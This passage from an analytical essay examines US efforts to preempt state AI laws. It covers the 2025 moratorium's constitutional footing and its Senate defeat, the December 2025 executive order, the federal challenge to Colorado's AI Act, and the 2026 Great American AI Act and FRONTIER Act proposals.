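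The moratorium seems closer to the airline law than to the betting law, which gave nobody a federal right to take bets. The moratorium would have left companies free to sell and use AI without obeying certain state rules. The main difference from the airline law is that Congress had regulated airlines for decades and was cutting back its own rules at the same time. The House bill contained no federal rules for AI companies, and Weil called such sweeping preemption without a substantial federal policy "unprecedented". A court could have treated this difference as decisive. The moratorium would probably still have met the second requirement, but this was less certain than its supporters assumed.

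### Can Congress forbid states to act?

The second requirement comes from the anti-commandeering doctrine, under which Congress may not order states to govern as it wishes. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) applies the doctrine to the moratorium. In New York v. United States (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make states take ownership of radioactive waste if they failed to arrange for its disposal. In Printz v. United States (1997), it ruled that Congress could not make local police run background checks on gun buyers.

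Hung concedes that the moratorium "does not command action", but argues that taking away a state's power to regulate can have much the same practical effect. This concedes more than necessary, because in Murphy the Court rejected the distinction between ordering a state to act and forbidding it to act. States could therefore have challenged the moratorium even though it only forbade action, and the outcome would then have depended on whether it regulated private actors. Hung is less reliable on the bill itself, describing the provision as having no definitions or exceptions when the House text had both.

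The time limit would not have helped the moratorium much either. In Printz, the federal government argued that the background checks would burden police only slightly, and only until a national system was ready. The Court refused to weigh that burden against the law's benefits. Zweifel-Keegan does not explain why a moratorium would be more defensible, but if the reason is that states would get their powers back, that argument is stronger in politics than in court.

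### Does the internet tax precedent fit?

Zweifel-Keegan describes the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a ban on new state taxes on internet access or online sales, but for online sales it banned only "multiple and discriminatory" taxes. A state could still tax a book sold online in the same way as a book sold in a shop. This makes the act a closer model for the moratorium than he suggests, since the moratorium's exceptions also protected laws that treated AI like comparable systems.

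The act also weakens his claim that preemption needs a positive federal policy. Frazier and Thierer point out that Congress displaced state taxes without creating a federal tax to replace them. But states had much more to lose in 2025. The act affected only certain taxes, while Weil lists privacy, public safety, election integrity and children's mental health among the subjects of the state AI laws at risk.

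Zweifel-Keegan says the federalism argument "held water" for the tax moratorium, and Hung says the act passed judicial review, but neither names a court decision. The act is good evidence that Congress was willing to pass this kind of moratorium and keep renewing it, but weaker evidence of how judges would have treated one on AI.

Zweifel-Keegan is right that state AI laws are less closely connected to interstate commerce than taxes on online sales are. Such a tax falls directly on a transaction that often crosses state lines, while a state AI law may cover how a landlord picks tenants or how a school uses cameras. But the Supreme Court lets Congress regulate local economic activity that, taken as a whole, substantially affects interstate commerce, and AI companies sell to the whole country. After he wrote his analysis, the House also limited the ban to AI that had "entered into interstate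 commerce". The moratorium would probably have met Murphy's first requirement despite the weaker connection that worried him.

The Senate version would have raised a different constitutional question, because states could refuse the money. In NFIB v. Sebelius (2012), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten states' existing Medicaid funding to make them expand the programme. If Cantwell was right about the 25 June text, states could have made a similar complaint, since they would have lost access to existing grants unless they accepted a new condition. Their case would have been weaker, because Medicaid takes up a far larger share of state budgets than BEAD. The final compromise weakened it further, at least on Cruz's account of how the department would run the programme, because states could refuse the new money without affecting their old grants.

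## Why did it fail, and what has he said about later attempts?

The moratorium never reached a court because Republicans could not agree on it. Zweifel-Keegan described their differences in a column for the IAPP the week after Congress passed the budget bill. (The column's title refers to the 118th Congress, but these events took place in the 119th.) Democrats all opposed the moratorium, so he focused on congressional Republicans, whom he divided into three groups.

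Cruz and Guthrie, whom Zweifel-Keegan calls the "Commerce Chairs", took similar approaches to commercial AI and had the support of their party's leaders and the White House. But as opposition grew in his own party, Guthrie admitted, "We didn't socialize it throughout the Republican conference as well as we should've." Zweifel-Keegan writes that Trump's base seemed to dismiss the proposal as a "secret Big Tech ploy".

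Blackburn is one of the "kids-first purists", who put protecting children online ahead of other technology bills. The "would-be guardrail builders" include Obernolte and Young, who saw the moratorium as time for Congress to write federal rules. Young apparently wanted a shorter pause that would end with Trump's term. Blackburn also wanted federal rules, but wanted Congress to pass them before restraining the states.

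Zweifel-Keegan mentions Republicans who defended states' rights but does not treat them as a separate group. They may have mattered more than that suggests. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that a group of Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. House members including Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said they would not support the final bill if the provision stayed. The House had passed its own version by one vote, so the moratorium could have failed there even if the Senate had kept it.

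### The deal between Blackburn and Cruz

The compromise of 30 June shortened the pause and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's image or likeness, two of Blackburn's priorities. But to be exempt, a law also had to avoid placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

That condition could have cancelled the exemption. If a state makes chatbot companies protect their teenage users, nearly all of the law's burden falls on AI, and a company could call that disproportionate. In a letter, 130 organisations warned that the clause could still doom state child safety laws. Andrews reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology thought it might lead to many lawsuits and a different kind of patchwork.

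In the IAPP column, Zweifel-Keegan writes that the letter appears to have prompted Blackburn's reversal. Cruz would not remove the clause, and she abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it.

The clause is probably only part of the explanation. Blackburn complained in her statement that the text did too little for "kids, creators and conservatives", but she also said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework. Rewording the text could not have met that second objection, and she had made much the same point in May. On the Senate floor, she said that Congress "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology" and that the states had done so. The compromise was therefore an exception to her usual position, and the letter gave her a reason to return to that position. Cruz partly blamed "outside interests".

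### Why the vote was 99 to 1

Senators were far more divided than the final count suggests. According to Andrews, four Republican senators, including Blackburn, had vocally opposed the moratorium from the start of the Senate debate. With the 47 Democrats and independents, they would have had 51 votes to delete it. Without Blackburn they would have had 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. Other Republicans may have had private doubts, but based on senators' public positions, her vote could have decided the outcome.

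Once she changed sides, supporters had little to gain by voting to keep a provision that was about to lose. Cruz himself voted to delete it, minutes after telling the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Cantwell said the vote showed that senators could not "just run over good state consumer protection laws". Some senators surely agreed with her, but Cruz had not changed his mind about state AI laws. Cantwell also said that the Senate now had time to write a national framework. Zweifel-Keegan noticed that every side thought the defeat confirmed its own view.

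### What he expected next

Guthrie said the idea of a moratorium would not go away. Zweifel-Keegan agreed in the IAPP column, writing that the only question was whether Republicans would combine it with federal AI policies or again just ask for more time. Supporters did try again within months.

He also thought two bills that Blackburn championed were "much less likely to move forward this term" because her reversal had angered the leaders of both commerce committees. The Kids Online Safety Act would require online platforms to protect minors, and the NO FAKES Act would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness.

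Events up to mid-2026 fit this forecast. In March 2026, the White House was still asking Congress for federal protection against unauthorised digital replicas, and in June the House committee was still considering a package of children's safety bills. But this is weak evidence that Blackburn's reversal hurt either bill's chances, since Congress had already failed to pass them before she changed her position.

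Children's safety fared better. In 2026, Zweifel-Keegan gave a talk with Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. Their slides, *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026* (Rice and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), noted "increased momentum" in Congress on chatbots for children and named Cruz as one of the senators involved. By then, Cruz was pursuing the subject without Blackburn's two bills.

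### The executive order of December 2025

Supporters next tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Congress left it out of the final text, the second such failure of the year, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues One Rule Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation*. President Trump then signed an executive order instead, on 11 December. A draft had leaked on 20 November.

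A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so the order told federal officials to put pressure on the states instead:

- The attorney general would set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), it could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal law preempts it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.
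- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026.
- States with such laws would lose access to leftover BEAD money.
- White House advisers would draft a preemption law for Congress.

The argument from existing federal law was hard to make because Congress had passed so few laws on AI. The lack of a federal rule had troubled critics of the moratorium, and now it was also a problem for the Justice Department.

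On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress its recommendations, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and opposed any new federal body to regulate AI. EPIC called the recommendations "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Rice and Zweifel-Keegan covered both documents briefly in their slides, which seem to date from early May. They wrote that the order "does not itself preempt state AI laws" and that there was "no movement" from the task force. They advised, "Don't count on a federal uniform standard". Congress had not passed one by December 2026.

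The slide's remark about the task force may have been literally true, but the federal government had already begun to fight a state AI law in court. On 24 April, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against the Colorado AI Act. The department did not respond when a reporter asked whether this was part of the task force's work, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

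Rice and Zweifel-Keegan also wrote that the order would not preempt "kids safety laws". That exception applied to the law the White House would propose to Congress, according to JD Supra's *State Enforcement in the Wake of Trump Executive Order*. It did not protect such laws from challenge by the Justice Department.

### What happened to the Colorado AI Act

The Justice Department argued that the Colorado act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the act tried to prevent algorithmic discrimination but exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction.

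The legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, before the court acted, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May. According to Rice and Zweifel-Keegan, who summarised it while it was still a bill, it removed the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the risk assessments, made the act mainly about transparency, and limited consumers' rights to cases in which a decision goes against them. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

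Colorado gave up many of the rules that the moratorium would have blocked, though no federal statute or court ruling required it to. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but it was not the only cause. Polis had doubts when he signed the original act in 2024, and legislators had already argued over revisions in 2025. The replacement still places special duties on automated decisions, so the House moratorium would probably have blocked it too.

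Federal agencies continued to oppose state AI laws after Colorado's retreat. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt an act like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the Justice Department supported xAI in a second case, against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology. This time the department filed a statement of interest, which tells a court the government's view.

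### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which combined preemption with federal rules. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan wrote that the draft mainly addressed catastrophic risk from the most powerful AI models. Large developers would have to disclose how they manage the risks, report serious incidents, and have licensed private organisations audit them twice a year. He pointed out that California, New York and Illinois had already developed similar rules, though without licensing auditors, so the draft would "nationalize the model that is being hammered out in the states".

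In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. They could still regulate how people use or deploy AI, and their general laws would remain in force. In Zweifel-Keegan's view, this "appears to allow for the proliferation" of state laws on use and deployment. The moratorium in the 2025 House text would have lasted ten years, covered the use of AI as well as its development, and put no federal rules in place of the state ones.

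The proposals differ most clearly in which laws they would have blocked. The rights in state privacy laws to opt out of automated decisions were vulnerable under the 2025 proposal but would probably have survived the 2026 draft, because they concern the use of AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document from Trahan's office, according to which the draft would have blocked a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The document also says the three states' laws on the most powerful models would be "federalized", though the draft itself did not distinguish this from preemption.

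Zweifel-Keegan was sensible to hedge with "appears," because some laws cover both development and use. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the example of a chatbot law. A state could probably still regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but a rule that forced the company to change how it trains or tests the model before release might count as regulating development.

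He was less cautious about the fines. He wrote that the draft would "vastly expand" the states' limits on liability, because it allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, while he understood the state laws to cap the total at between $1 million and $3 million. On his reading, a developer that left one violation uncorrected for 30 days could owe $30 million under the draft, ten times the most any of the states could demand. FPF thought the draft might be less strict than the state laws, which do not clearly limit the fine for a continuing violation to $1 million a day and, on its reading, might let a state punish several violations on the same day. The disagreement matters because the case for replacing state laws is stronger if the federal rules are at least as tough.

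### Objections from both sides

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake". He thought the draft would turn existing state rules from a floor into a "federal ceiling" and prevent states from responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

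The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes a harsher critic, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, who said the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". Her claim is hard to reconcile with the draft, which included new federal duties and spared state laws on the use of AI. It is stronger for laws that regulate how companies build their models.

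On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter". The industry group NetChoice objected to the audits because it feared they could expose trade secrets. Obernolte and Trahan had added federal rules to make preemption easier to accept, but the rules also drew opposition.

In July, they introduced the part on powerful models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, rules for people who deploy or use AI, protections for minors or states' own purchases. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised the preemption and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

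### The dispute in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, neither the Justice Department nor the Federal Trade Commission had won a court ruling that federal law overrides a state AI law, and the FRONTIER Act had not become law. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it by January 2027, when the current Congress ends and Democrats take control. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it.

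In November Trahan proposed a major change called "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more. This largely answers Carson's complaint about a federal ceiling, and it is close to what Kemp, California's privacy regulator, had asked for in 2025. It gives companies less of what they want, because they could still face stricter rules in some states.

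The two sides had moved closer on whether Congress should act. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). At a debate on 1 December, all three panellists agreed that AI needed more oversight (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies wanted consistent national rules.

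Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, was willing to let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he wanted states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and he objected to a three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His own bill, which would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, overlaps with the federal proposal.

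Meanwhile, states kept using laws they already had. In an October column in *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan described lawsuits that eight state attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, had filed against OpenAI, mainly under consumer protection law. They accused the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe while exposing minors to harm. Consumer protection laws do not single out AI, so even the 2025 moratorium probably would not have blocked most of these claims.

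California may soon test how much room a federal law would leave the states. In November, experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that AI developers report how far they have automated their own research. In his December column, Zweifel-Keegan compared this with the RSI Safety Act, a House bill that would require developers to send similar reports to the Commerce Department every quarter, and thought California's proposal went further. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would probably have stopped California from adopting the recommendation, because the recommendation would create a new duty on developers concerning risk transparency. Under Trahan's floor, California could adopt it if the state rule counted as more protective than the federal one, though Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide that.
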